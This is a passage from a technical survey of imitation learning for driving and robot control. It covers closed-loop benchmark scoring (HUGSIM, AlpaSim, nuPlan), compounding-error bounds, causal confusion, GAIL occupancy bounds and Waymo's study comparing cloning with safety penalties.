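*CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that fine-tuning UniAD on generated near-crashes reduced the distance between its three-second plans and the reference path from 16.8 m to 2.0 m on those scenes. On NeuroNCAP, however, its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, with fewer crashes into stationary vehicles but more head-on ones.

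### Scores that drop to zero

The nuPlan benchmark, which the driverless-car company Motional released in 2021, covers more ordinary driving. The controller drives in 15-second scenarios, using a map and a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. An at-fault collision with a vehicle or person sets the scenario's score to zero. Otherwise the score depends on progress, comfort, speed and the time left before a possible collision.

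HUGSIM applies a similar rule at every step, with rendered camera images. It has 436 scenarios built from four public driving datasets. In *HUGSIM* (2024), the easy scenarios have little or no moving traffic, while the hard and extreme ones include vehicles that try to hit the controller's car. With the weights given in *PlanWAM* (2026), the score is

$$\text{HD-Score}=R_c\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{NC}_t\cdot\mathrm{DAC}_t\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}_t+2\,\mathrm{COM}_t}{7}$$

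Here $R_c$ is the fraction of the route completed and $T$ is the number of steps. At each step, NC is 1 if there is no collision, DAC is 1 if the car is on the drivable area, TTC is 1 if no collision is imminent, and COM is 1 if the ride is comfortable. If NC or DAC is 0, the score for that step is 0, and a collision also ends the run.

Suppose the full route takes 100 steps. Controller A finishes it without a collision but follows the car in front too closely for 28 steps, each of which earns 2/7. Its total is 72 + 8 = 80, so its score is 0.80. Controller B drives perfectly for 79 steps, heads toward a parked car for four steps that also earn 2/7 each, and hits it on the next, with 84% of the route done. Its total is 79 + 8/7 + 0 = 80.1 over 84 steps, and its score is 0.84 × 80.1/84, which also rounds to 0.80. B loses one step's credit for the crash itself, and most of its loss comes from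 the 16 steps it never drove.

This example scores the path the car drives. HUGSIM's official version scores the whole planned path at each step, so a bad plan can lose points even if the car never carries it out. *Argus* (2026) separates the two versions and lists three sets of HUGSIM scenarios in use, with 436, 345 and 88 scenarios. Published scores are therefore hard to compare. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports a score of 30.1 out of 100 without training on HUGSIM, and Zhang and colleagues took first place in HUGSIM's own challenge with a smoothed planner that scores 31.0. Single runs are also noisy. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 12 points when the same run is repeated, though the average over many scenarios stays fairly stable.

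AlpaSim, a simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has a simpler scoring rule, which *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) describes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than 4 m to either side of the human driver's path. Otherwise it scores min(p/0.8, 1), where p is the car's progress relative to the human's.

A controller that crashes in 25 of 100 scenes and drives the rest well averages 0.75, the same as one that never crashes but covers only 60% of the human's distance in every scene (0.6/0.8 = 0.75). A crash sets the score for that scene to zero, but when scores are averaged across scenes, more progress in other scenes can make up for it.

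AlpaSim counts front and side impacts as the controller's fault, but not rear ones, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so a car behind cannot brake if the controller does. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), the controller caused a collision in 35 of 150 scenes without automatic emergency braking. With braking added, 9 of those 35 scenes still ended in an at-fault collision, 9 got full marks and 11 ended with another vehicle hitting the controller's car from behind. Some of those 11 scenes would probably have ended harmlessly on a real road, because the driver behind would have braked too.

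### What the scores leave out

Recorded traffic doesn't react to the controller, so it can make a careful controller look bad. It can also hide aggression, because no one has to swerve or brake for the controller in a way that the benchmark could count. Scripted attackers have the opposite problem. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replayed the original human drives through HUGSIM. These replays scored 0.88 in scenarios without inserted vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them. The replayed drives cannot respond to the attackers, so the scores don't measure human skill, but they show how much a HUGSIM score depends on handling the inserted vehicles. nuPlan offers traffic that follows a simple car-following rule and brakes for the car ahead, but this is much simpler than the behavior of a pedestrian who hesitates at the curb.

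An average score can obscure how well a model performs basic skills. Gao and colleagues compared two models that both score 0.46 on HUGSIM and found that one completes 51% of right-angle turns and the other 68%. Failed turns account for only about a tenth of the points the models lose on that benchmark. The problem barely shows up on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded positions. Four leading models planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully on NAVSIM, but completed between 9% and 68% when they had to drive the turns in three simulators, depending on the model and the simulator.

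**Faulty sensors and slippery roads.** Safety-Gymnasium's usual lidar has no errors, and nuPlan gives the controller a ready-made list of objects. Simulators that render camera images test perception, but only in conditions they can render. NeuroNCAP has no rain. It also has no pedestrian targets, because its renderer cannot handle bodies that change shape. In HUGSIM, moving pedestrians can look blurred. NeuroNCAP also doesn't model friction or control delay, so it cannot test whether a controller leaves more room on a wet road.

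**Rare events.** Passing all 1,000 scenes in AlpaSim's hidden test set would show, by the 3/N rule, only that a controller fails in less than 0.3% of such scenes. That still allows one failure in every few hundred 20-second clips, which would be a terrible record on the road. Unusual layouts are also scarce in the test sets. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) notes that general driving datasets treat highway work zones as incidental. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored about 93 out of 100 on ordinary nuPlan scenes in 2023 but 53.0 in the work zones of *Dash2Sim* (2026), under the same scoring method. It rarely hit anything there but often failed to make progress, partly because it cannot change lanes.

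Benchmarks that concentrate on dangerous events avoid some of this problem. NavSafe-∞ has 280 such scenarios. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned controllers succeeded in 62% of them, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. These rates measure how well a controller copes once an emergency has begun. Converting them into crashes per mile would also require knowing how often emergencies happen, which can depend on how the controller drives.

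An average cost of 20 meets Safety-Gymnasium's customary limit. It could come from a robot that spends 20 steps in hazards in every run, or from one that has 98 clean runs out of 100 and spends the other two 1,000-step runs entirely inside a hazard. Papadopoulos and Vouros note that a limit can also apply to each step instead of the whole run. A limit of zero per step allows no violations, so both robots would fail it. The nearest equivalent in driving is to publish the number of collisions next to the score. The *Guarded Latent TransFuser* report does this for AlpaSim, listing scenes with an at-fault collision or road departure and the distance driven per such scene.

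## Why does a copy of a safe expert end up in unsafe states?

Cao and Borrelli's networks sometimes broke the track limits even though the filtered expert they copied never did. The best-known cause of such failures is small errors that compound. A copy can also fail because its training loss doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones, because the recordings contain hardly any recoveries, or because the network responds to the wrong cue.

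### Small errors that add up

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a test in a racing video game. Researchers recorded a person driving and fitted a linear formula that turned the screen image into a steering angle. The formula did almost as well on recordings held back from training as on the training data, so it had not simply memorised the training data. But when the formula steered the car, the car failed three or four times a lap.

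In Bagnell's explanation, a slightly wrong steering angle moves the car off the middle of the road. The next image then looks unlike most of the training images, so the policy is more likely to make another error, and the car drifts toward the edge, where the human driver hardly ever drove. *Covariate shift* is this difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches.

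Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the run. To see why, take a run of T steps in which the expert never has a bad step. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the copy's action differs from the expert's in the states the expert reaches at step t. Until its first mistake the copy is in exactly those states, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case, every step from then on is bad, which makes T − t + 1 bad steps. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

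$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)$$

If the error rate is the same ε at every step, this comes to εT(T+1)/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, that is about 500 bad steps, or half the run. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the same error rate would produce one bad step on average. For a 100-step run, the two figures are about 5 and 0.1. So when mistakes do affect later steps, a run ten times as long can have about a hundred times as many bad steps.

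The published bound is T²ε, about twice as large. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this bound, in which ε is an average over the run, so the mistakes may all come early. A copy that always gets the first step wrong, but would act correctly in all the expert's later states, also has an average error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps. If it never recovers, all 1,000 steps are bad.

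Most mistakes are not that serious, because a driver who drifts 10 cm to one side can steer back. Ross and colleagues account for this with a number u, the most extra cost a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over right after it. The extra cost of a run of T steps is then at most uTε, where ε is the copy's error rate. If the expert can always limit the damage to five bad steps, a copy with an error rate of 0.001 adds at most five bad steps per 1,000.

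This bound has two limitations. Its ε is the copy's error rate in the states the copy itself visits, but behaviour cloning measures that rate only in the states the expert visits. Also, u is not small near a wall. Once a car is in the backward reachable tube, it will crash even with the expert driving, so a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the run.

### When longer runs do no harm

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, but the error rate also depends on the amount of data, and longer demonstrations contain more data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that longer runs may do no harm if the policy is trained with log-loss. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. It suits actions chosen from a list,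 such as "steer left" and "steer right."

A simplified argument shows how the length of the run can drop out. Imagine K candidate rules, one of which is the expert's, and let training pick any rule that agrees with all n demonstrations. A rule that departs from the expert in a fraction δ of runs has a probability of $(1-\delta)^n$ of agreeing with every demonstration. With 95% confidence, then, no rule that passes departs from the expert in more than about

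$$\delta\approx\frac{\ln(20K)}{n}$$

of runs. For a single rule this is the 3/N rule for clean test records. For a million rules and 10,000 demonstrations it gives 0.17%, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 100,000.

Steering angles and braking forces vary continuously, so a copy departs from the expert on almost every run. Braking at 4.49 m/s² where the expert brakes at 4.5 is enough to count. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner who sees n exact points on a smooth curve can get within about 1/n of the curve on average and still give the wrong value at essentially every new point. The error rate ε is then 1, which makes a bound of T²ε useless. Engineers can round the actions to a fixed list of values, but the rounding errors can compound too.

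### Continuous actions

With continuous actions, what matters is whether a small error shrinks or grows, and this depends on how the policy responds to being slightly off course. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, write the gap between the robot's state and a training state as a system with its own dynamics. In the simplest case a robot sets its sideways speed directly. If it is a distance e to the right of the demonstrated path and moves right at speed k·e, the gap after t seconds is

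$$e(t)=e(0)\,e^{kt}$$

The gap halves every 1.4 seconds with k = −0.5 and doubles every 1.4 seconds with k = +0.5. An expert who stays exactly on the path only shows what to do at e = 0, where both policies choose a sideways speed of zero, so the two policies have the same imitation loss.

An engineer who knows how the robot moves would choose the negative k. Simchowitz and colleagues ask what happens when the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. They consider systems that look harmless. If something pushes the system off course, the effect dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic (the same state always gives the same action). They prove that if a learning method returns smooth, deterministic policies, then on some system of this kind its error in use is at least of the order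 of

$$1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. H is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon_n$ is the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own states from n demonstrations. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Here they are with one choice of numbers. The state consists of two quantities, p and q, and p should stay at zero. With no control, the next values are:

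- **System A:** p becomes 1.4p + 0.6q, and q becomes −0.6p + 0.2q.
- **System B:** p becomes −0.9p + 0.6q, and q becomes 0.2q.

Both systems settle to zero on their own. In system A, p alone would grow by 40% a step, but a positive p pushes q below zero, and q then pulls p back.

The controller can add any amount to p and q at each step. The demonstrations start with p at zero and q nonzero. In both systems the expert subtracts 0.6q from p, which keeps p at zero while q shrinks by 80% a step, so the recordings from A and B are the same.

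A copy has to subtract 0.6q as well. But this cancels the effect of q that kept system A stable, so p now depends on how the copy responds to it. If the copy adds a·p, p is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B. The demonstrations contain no information about a, because p is zero throughout.

| Copy's response a | Factor per step in A | Factor per step in B |
|---|---|---|
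| −1.4 (A's expert) | 0 | −2.3 |
| +0.9 (B's expert) | 2.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| −0.25 (best compromise) | 1.15 | −1.15 |

No single value of a works for both systems. Even with the best compromise, an error in p grows by 15% per step, so a 1 mm error exceeds 1 m after 50 steps.

The failure also requires an initial error in p. In the full construction, half the runs start in a different region, where the expert follows a curve that no finite set of demonstrations determines exactly. The expert gets from there to zero in one step, but the copy lands slightly off zero, in states that no demonstration covers.

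Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not copy the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built on this idea and found that random actions gave smaller errors in the long run than any learned policy. As an ordinary clone trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error when controlling the system rose.

The result depends on its assumptions. If the learner knew the dynamics, it could consider only policies that keep the true system stable, and the error in use would be at most a fixed multiple of the imitation error, however long the run. The multiple is 15, for example, if the effect of a push shrinks by a fifth at each step and the policy's action changes by at most one unit per unit of state. If the learner could try its policy out, it could tell from one step with p away from zero whether it was in A or B. And if the expert's data were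 spread out in all directions instead of lying along p = 0, the demonstrations would show the right response.

The policy must also be smooth and have no memory or clock. A copy that uses a = −1.4 on odd steps and a = 0.9 on even steps brings p to zero within two steps in either system, though p may first grow to 2.3 times its size. Action chunking, in which a robot commits to several actions at a time, is a practical way to avoid the same restriction.

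A more sophisticated policy no longer solves the problem when a system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can double at every step, growing from 1 mm to 1 m in ten steps, even though the expert keeps the system stable. This holds for every learning method and every kind of policy, including random policies and those with memory, provided the system has enough state variables. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) conclude that the demonstrations themselves have to change in this case.

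These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee for cloning under the stated assumptions, but they don't predict how fast errors will grow in a particular car. Engineers usually know fairly well how that car will respond to steering.

### Errors of equal size and unequal danger

As the two braking copies showed, squared error does not depend on an error's direction. If a robot's expert passes a door post with 5 cm to spare, a copy that drifts 10 cm toward the post and hits it has the same squared error as one that drifts 10 cm away from it.

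Training can discourage a larger safety margin. If the copy's sideways errors follow a bell curve around the expert's path with a standard deviation of 5 cm, it hits the post on 16% of passes. Aiming 5 cm further from the post would cut this to 2.3% but double the mean squared error, from 25 to 50 cm², so training to reduce that error would move the copy back toward the post.

The loss also doesn't depend on where errors happen. A copy that is 10 cm off in the 1% of states next to the post and 1 cm off everywhere else has a mean squared error of 1.99 cm². A copy that is 1.5 cm off everywhere has a mean squared error of 2.25 cm². The first has the lower loss, but only the second is sure to clear the post.

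This matters most if the copy cannot match the expert everywhere, for example because its camera misses something the expert could see. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that such a learner has to make some mistakes, and that it needs to interact with its surroundings to find out which ones have serious consequences. Bagnell points out that the real goal in driving may be to avoid crashing rather than to match steering angles. He suggests replacing the expert's action in the training data with an estimate of how hard it would be for the expert to recover from each possible action.

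Squared error causes a different problem when the expert has two good options. If half the demonstrations pass a pillar 60 cm to the left and half pass it 60 cm to the right, the single prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, which goes straight into the pillar. Policies that can represent several possible actions, such as diffusion policies, avoid this averaging.

### Recoveries that nobody recorded

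A copy that drifts off course needs to know how to get back. *Interactive IL*, a set of lecture slides, identifies the lack of training data on recovery as the main problem with behaviour cloning. Careful experts make this worse because they stray less often and so provide fewer examples of recovery. If a driver's distance from the middle of the lane follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cm, an hour of recording at ten frames a second contains about 1,600 frames in which the car is more than 40 cm off. For a steadier driver with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the expected number is about two.

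The wall example shows what a copy might do without such data. The expert always starts braking 12 m from the wall, at 10 m/s, and brakes at 4.5 m/s². A copy that starts braking 0.15 seconds late, at 10.5 m, is still in the safe set, because braking at the full 5 m/s² would stop it half a metre short of the wall. But 4.5 m/s² is the only braking rate in the recordings, and if the copy uses it here too, it hits the wall at 2.3 m/s.

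A robot can also end up in unfamiliar states without making a mistake. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a robot arm learning air hockey from a person. If the puck arrives at an angle or speed that the person never dealt with, an ordinary clone can miss it. Here the environment causes the covariate shift, and the robot's wrong response can increase it.

### Cues that accompany the expert's action

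When a driver brakes, a light on the dashboard comes on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to brake from images showing both the road and the dashboard. It can predict braking very well from the light alone. But when the network is driving, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking. If engineers cover the dashboard in the images, the network drives better despite having less information, because it has to rely on what is ahead, such as a pedestrian.

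*Causal confusion* is this reliance on a cue that correlates with the expert's action but doesn't cause it. The previous action is often such a cue. If a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 50 frames on average, the rule "do the same as in the last frame" is right 98% of the time, but a car that follows it and starts with its brakes off will never brake.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs in simple control tasks and Atari games, in some cases as a small number on the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks without the extra input approached the expert's scores, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the network given its previous action had lower error on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

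They also cite driving tests that Wang and colleagues ran in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving data better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so that difference alone is uncertain, but the network with past positions also needed more than twice as many interventions.

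Removing past information from the network's inputs isn't always possible. Bagnell describes a drone that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees. It sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. He thinks memory is the best hope of fixing this, but memory also gives the network access to its past actions. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert about selected states. Ten inputs give 1,024 subsets, so the search has to be selective.

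More recent driving networks have a similar weakness. A car moving at 10 m/s will usually travel about 30 m in the next three seconds, whatever its cameras show. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) finds that common designs give the planner direct access to the car's own motion, so it can skip the harder task of interpreting the scene. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), planners have achieved competitive results using only the car's own motion and navigation instructions, and such shortcuts remain an open problem.

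It is harder to say how much of the failure on the road comes from causal confusion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the drop in performance between open-loop and closed-loop tests to it. As evidence, the paper presents a network that learns more from its perception outputs and less from the expert's exact path, and successfully completes 49% of Bench2Drive routes. This result fits the explanation, but the extra training signal could have helped for other reasons.

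*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers reject the label and attribute these failures to covariate shift. The two explanations are compatible, because a misleading cue does no harm while the expert is driving but becomes dangerous when the copy's own actions determine the cue. The paper treats all these failures as a persistent hazard of imitation learning, since researchers have so far needed a separate fix for each case or expensive help from an expert during training.

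### What unlimited data would fix

If engineers could record the same expert forever, in the same conditions in which the copy will later drive, the copy's error in the expert's states would fall to zero. This assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state and that the network can represent the expert's policy. With no errors, the copy would never leave those states, so there would be no compounding error and the direction of errors would no longer matter.

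With continuous actions, getting close to this limit can take a huge amount of data. In a version of Simchowitz and colleagues' problem where the imitation error falls with the square root of the number of demonstrations, adding 100 steps to the run multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 17,000.

If the network cannot match the expert exactly, both problems remain even with more data. In Bagnell's racing game, the car kept failing several times a lap no matter how much recorded driving it was trained on. DAgger, a method in which the expert also labels the states that the copy reaches, brought the failures close to zero with the same number of examples. So a linear formula could drive well, but training only on states the expert visited did not find one that did. More data doesn't help with the pillar either, because it only makes the average of left and right more precise.

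Recording the expert indefinitely would supply only some of the missing recoveries. It would eventually capture states that the expert rarely reaches, but not states that the expert never reaches. A perfect copy would need recoveries from those states only if a gust of wind or another driver pushed it into one.

Causal confusion would disappear if the network's input included the true cause and the recordings had enough moments when the cue and the cause disagree. Repeating the last action fails to predict the driver whenever the driver starts to brake, and with enough such moments a flexible network can learn what the driver was reacting to. But if the dashboard light always comes on in the same frame as the brake, the recordings alone cannot separate the cue from the cause. They also cannot do so if the driver braked for a siren that is missing from the network's input, because the previous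 action then remains useful for predicting the driver, however much data there is.

Guo and colleagues prove that more data cannot remove the shortcut in one design, where a small network adds corrections to a robot's existing controller, which stays fixed. The network learns from moments when a human operator takes over, and its target is the operator's action minus the controller's. If it also receives the controller's action as an input, it can cancel that action and output the operator's directly. They show that training the network is then equivalent to ordinary behaviour cloning on any dataset. The small network has to learn the whole action from a few takeovers, in the states where the much larger controller failed. With unlimited takeovers and a large enough network, it might succeed, but the existing controller would contribute nothing.

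## Can a controller match the expert's results and still break the constraints on the way?

Suppose a robot has to cross a 10 m corridor where the floor between 4 m and 6 m has just been mopped, except for a dry strip along one wall. The robot moves at 1 m/s and chooses an action ten times a second. The expert always takes the dry strip, which makes its route 11 m long. A controller trained to imitate the expert has no explicit rule against entering the wet patch, so whether it stays off depends on which part of the expert's behaviour it matches.

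### Endpoints, rewards, actions and occupancy

A copy can drive straight across the patch, violating the constraint for 20 steps, and still end up in the same place as the expert. If it also parks on the patch for an hour, it adds another 36,000 steps of violation and still reaches the same endpoint. Matching the endpoint therefore does not limit how many violations occur.

A controller can also match the expert's total reward and still break the constraints. Suppose the robot earns a point for each metre it gets closer to the far end. Every trip that reaches the far end earns 10 points, even if the robot spends an hour on the patch. Engineers could subtract a point for each second, which would rule out spending an hour there. But the straight route takes 10 seconds and the expert's takes 11, so a copy that crosses the patch would now earn more than the expert.

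Matching the expert's actions works better than matching its results. An exact copy never leaves the expert's route, so it never touches the patch, but small errors in an inexact copy can compound.

The occupancy measure, the strictest of the four targets, is how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expert spends no time on the patch, so a copy with the same occupancy measure doesn't either. If the match is slightly off, the copy can spend only a little time there.

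### Adversarial imitation

Engineers can't compare occupancy measures directly because the demonstrations are only a sample of the expert's behavior. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in that sample. Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that a controller that matched the sample exactly would avoid all of those pairs, including the many that are safe.

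Older methods compared the averages of a few chosen features, such as speed and distance to the goal. Two policies can agree on both averages even if one crosses the wet patch. To detect the crossing, these methods would need time spent on the patch as a feature, which means someone would already have written the constraint down. Ho and Ermon note more generally that these methods can fail to imitate the expert if no combination of the features explains the expert's behaviour.

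Their alternative, usually called GAIL, trains two networks against each other by repeating three steps:

1. The copy performs the task, usually in a simulator, and the computer records its state-action pairs.
2. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the copy's pairs from the expert's. Its output D is close to 1 for pairs that look like the copy's and close to 0 for pairs that look like the expert's.
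3. The copy takes a small reinforcement learning step that makes its average log D lower.

An ideal discriminator outputs D, the copy's share of the visits to each state-action pair. Only the copy visits the wet patch, so D is 1 there and log D is 0, the worst possible value. Where the copy and the expert go equally often, D is ½ and log D is −0.69. The copy therefore learns to avoid the patch without being told about it. But it gets the same value of 0 if it stops for a second on the dry strip, which the expert never does. GAIL discourages everything the expert doesn't do, whether it is forbidden or just unusual.

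Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid body learning to move, behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a task in which an arm reaches for a target. These scores are total rewards, so they don't measure whether a controller violated a separate constraint. GAIL also needed about as much practice as the experts had needed to learn by reinforcement learning, and a robot that practises in a real corridor will drive over the patch many times before it learns to avoid it.

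### How much cost a near-match allows

Write $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ for the share of its time that policy π spends in state s taking action a. Step t has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so later steps count for less and the shares add up to 1. If each step has a cost c(s,a) between 0 and 1, the expected discounted cost of a run is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

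Subtracting the expert's cost from the copy's gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{D_{TV}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E})}{1-\gamma}$$

The sum is largest if c is 1 on every pair where the copy spends more time than the expert and 0 on all others. It then equals the total extra time the copy spends on those pairs, which is the *total variation distance* $D_{TV}$. This distance is 0 for identical occupancy measures and 1 for measures with no overlap. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves the same bound for rewards between −R and R, with an extra factor of 2R, the width of that range. Costs between 0 and 1 have a range of width 1, so the factor is 1 here.

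With γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 and an expert who never breaks the constraint, the bound is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the copy's expected cost can be as high as 1. A copy could reach this by imitating the expert perfectly in 99% of runs and breaking the constraint at every step of the other 1%, or by breaking it on the first step of every run and behaving like the expert after that. Yet a distance of 0.01 is so small that even an ideal discriminator, given equal numbers of pairs from the copy and the expert, would identify only 50.5% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

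Discounting gives late violations little weight here too, so a copy that breaks the constraint at step 500 of every run can be within 0.00007 of the expert. Without discounting, the same argument shows that the expected number of violations in a run of T steps is at most T times the distance. For this bound to guarantee that 99% of 1,000-step runs are free of violations, the distance would have to be at most 0.00001.

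The guarantee from matching actions is much weaker. Xu and colleagues show that the distance between occupancy measures is at most the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities, measured in the expert's states, divided by 1 − γ. The second division by 1 − γ makes the limit on cost a hundred times as high in this example:

| What the copy matches | Limit on expected cost, exact match | Limit on expected cost, match off by 0.01 |
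|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | no limit | no limit |
| Total reward | no limit | no limit |
| Actions in the expert's states | 0 | 100 |
| Occupancy measure | 0 | 1 |

A policy that violates the constraints at every step accumulates a cost of 100, so matching the expert's actions to within 0.01 does not guarantee safety.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the worst case grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ) for cloning but only linearly for GAIL. They add that this doesn't make GAIL better overall, because the two methods reduce different kinds of error, and an error of 0.01 may be easy to reach in one and very hard in the other. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives similar bounds but limits GAIL's advantage to cases where training has produced a good discriminator.

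These proofs by Xu and colleagues also assume finitely many states and actions, but positions in a real corridor are continuous. A copy that drives 1 mm to one side of the expert visits almost none of the same states, so its distance from the expert is close to 1 and the bound is close to 100, even though the copy is safe. Under other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, a 1 mm shift is small. But then a copy that runs 1 mm over the edge of the patch is also close to an expert who runs along the edge. A small distance of this kind limits the cost only if the cost rises gradually as the robot gets nearer to the patch.

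### Waymo's comparison of cloning and penalties

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo, Google and UC Berkeley tested what imitation fails to teach a driving policy. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The policy received the positions of other road users, the map, the traffic lights and the route, and chose a steering angle and an acceleration. In testing, it drove each segment in a simulator while other road users repeated their recorded movements. A segment counted as a failure if the car hit anything or left the road at any moment.

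To find the hard segments, the researchers used about 86,000 examples labelled by people to train a separate model to predict whether one of Waymo's own planners would have a collision or a near miss. They then compared four ways of training on the full set of 6.4 million segments: cloning, a version of GAIL that uses the simulator's equations of motion, reinforcement learning with penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road, and cloning combined with these penalties.

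| Training method | Failures, all segments | Failures, hardest 1% | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 4.35% | 9.74% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial imitation | 2.48% | 7.28% | 99.6% |
| Penalties only | 6.66% | 5.29% | 77.8% |
| Cloning plus penalties | 3.35% | 3.72% | 95.3% |

The cloned policy covered almost exactly the same distance along the route as the human driver, but it crashed or left the road in about one in 23 segments. At that rate, a car would fail about once every four minutes of driving. Distance covered is close to an endpoint measure, so this result on real streets shows the same problem as the corridor example.

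Adding penalties to cloning reduced failures on the hardest segments by more than 60%. The combined method also made less progress, although its progress varied a lot between training runs. With training on only the hardest 10% of segments, its failure rate on the hardest 1% fell further, to 2.59%, but it covered only 87.6% of the human's distance. Cloning trained on the same segments had a failure rate of 5.79% and covered 98.1% of the distance. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy much less safe.

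The penalties start when the car is within 1 m of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and grow as it gets closer. Lu and colleagues also tried a penalty that applied only once the car had hit something or left the road, and this version failed more often.

Over all segments, however, adversarial imitation had the lowest failure rate, even without a penalty for collisions. The policy trained on penalties alone failed more often than the clone. In one of its recorded failures, it slowed down in an intersection, and the car behind, which was only replaying its recorded path, drove into it.

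Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of adversarial imitation by cause. Adversarial imitation had 16 scrapes along the side of another object and 8 road departures, while the combined method had 8 and 2. They attribute the difference to the collision penalty, without which training is not sensitive to a small scrape during otherwise realistic driving. The occupancy bound is consistent with this. A segment has 150 steps, so a policy that scrapes something for three steps in one segment out of 20 changes the share of time spent in each state by only 0.1%, which gives a discriminator very little to learn from.

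The combined method failed 40 times. In 15 of those failures, another vehicle hit the car because the car had departed from the recorded drive, though some of the other drivers would have braked in reality. In seven others, the car collided after entering a lane where it shouldn't have been. The penalties covered collisions and road edges but not traffic rules, which the policy could learn only from the demonstrations.

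### Closed-loop training since 2022

Unlike cloning, Lu and colleagues' combined method has the policy practise in a simulator and also penalises it. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, tested practice without penalties. During training, their model drives for two seconds on its own plan and then predicts the human driver's path from wherever it has ended up. It therefore trains on the results of its own errors and learns to steer back. Some of the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, and the rest repeats its recorded movements.

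This training cut the share of six-second runs with a collision from 10.13% to 2.08% at a busy intersection in Frankfurt, in tests where the car made a new plan every second. On nuScenes, a widely used set of city drives, the rate fell from 2.74% to 2.00%. The two models had nearly the same displacement error on nuScenes, meaning the average distance from the human's path, so that measure would not have revealed the difference in collisions.

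The ordinary model also collided more often when it planned more often. In Frankfurt, it collided in 1.43% of runs when it followed one plan for the full six seconds, and in 14.04% when it made a new plan every half second. Planning more often should help the car respond to what others do, but each new plan also starts from the model's own earlier errors, so they can compound. With closed-loop training, the model collided in 5.81% of runs when it planned every half second.

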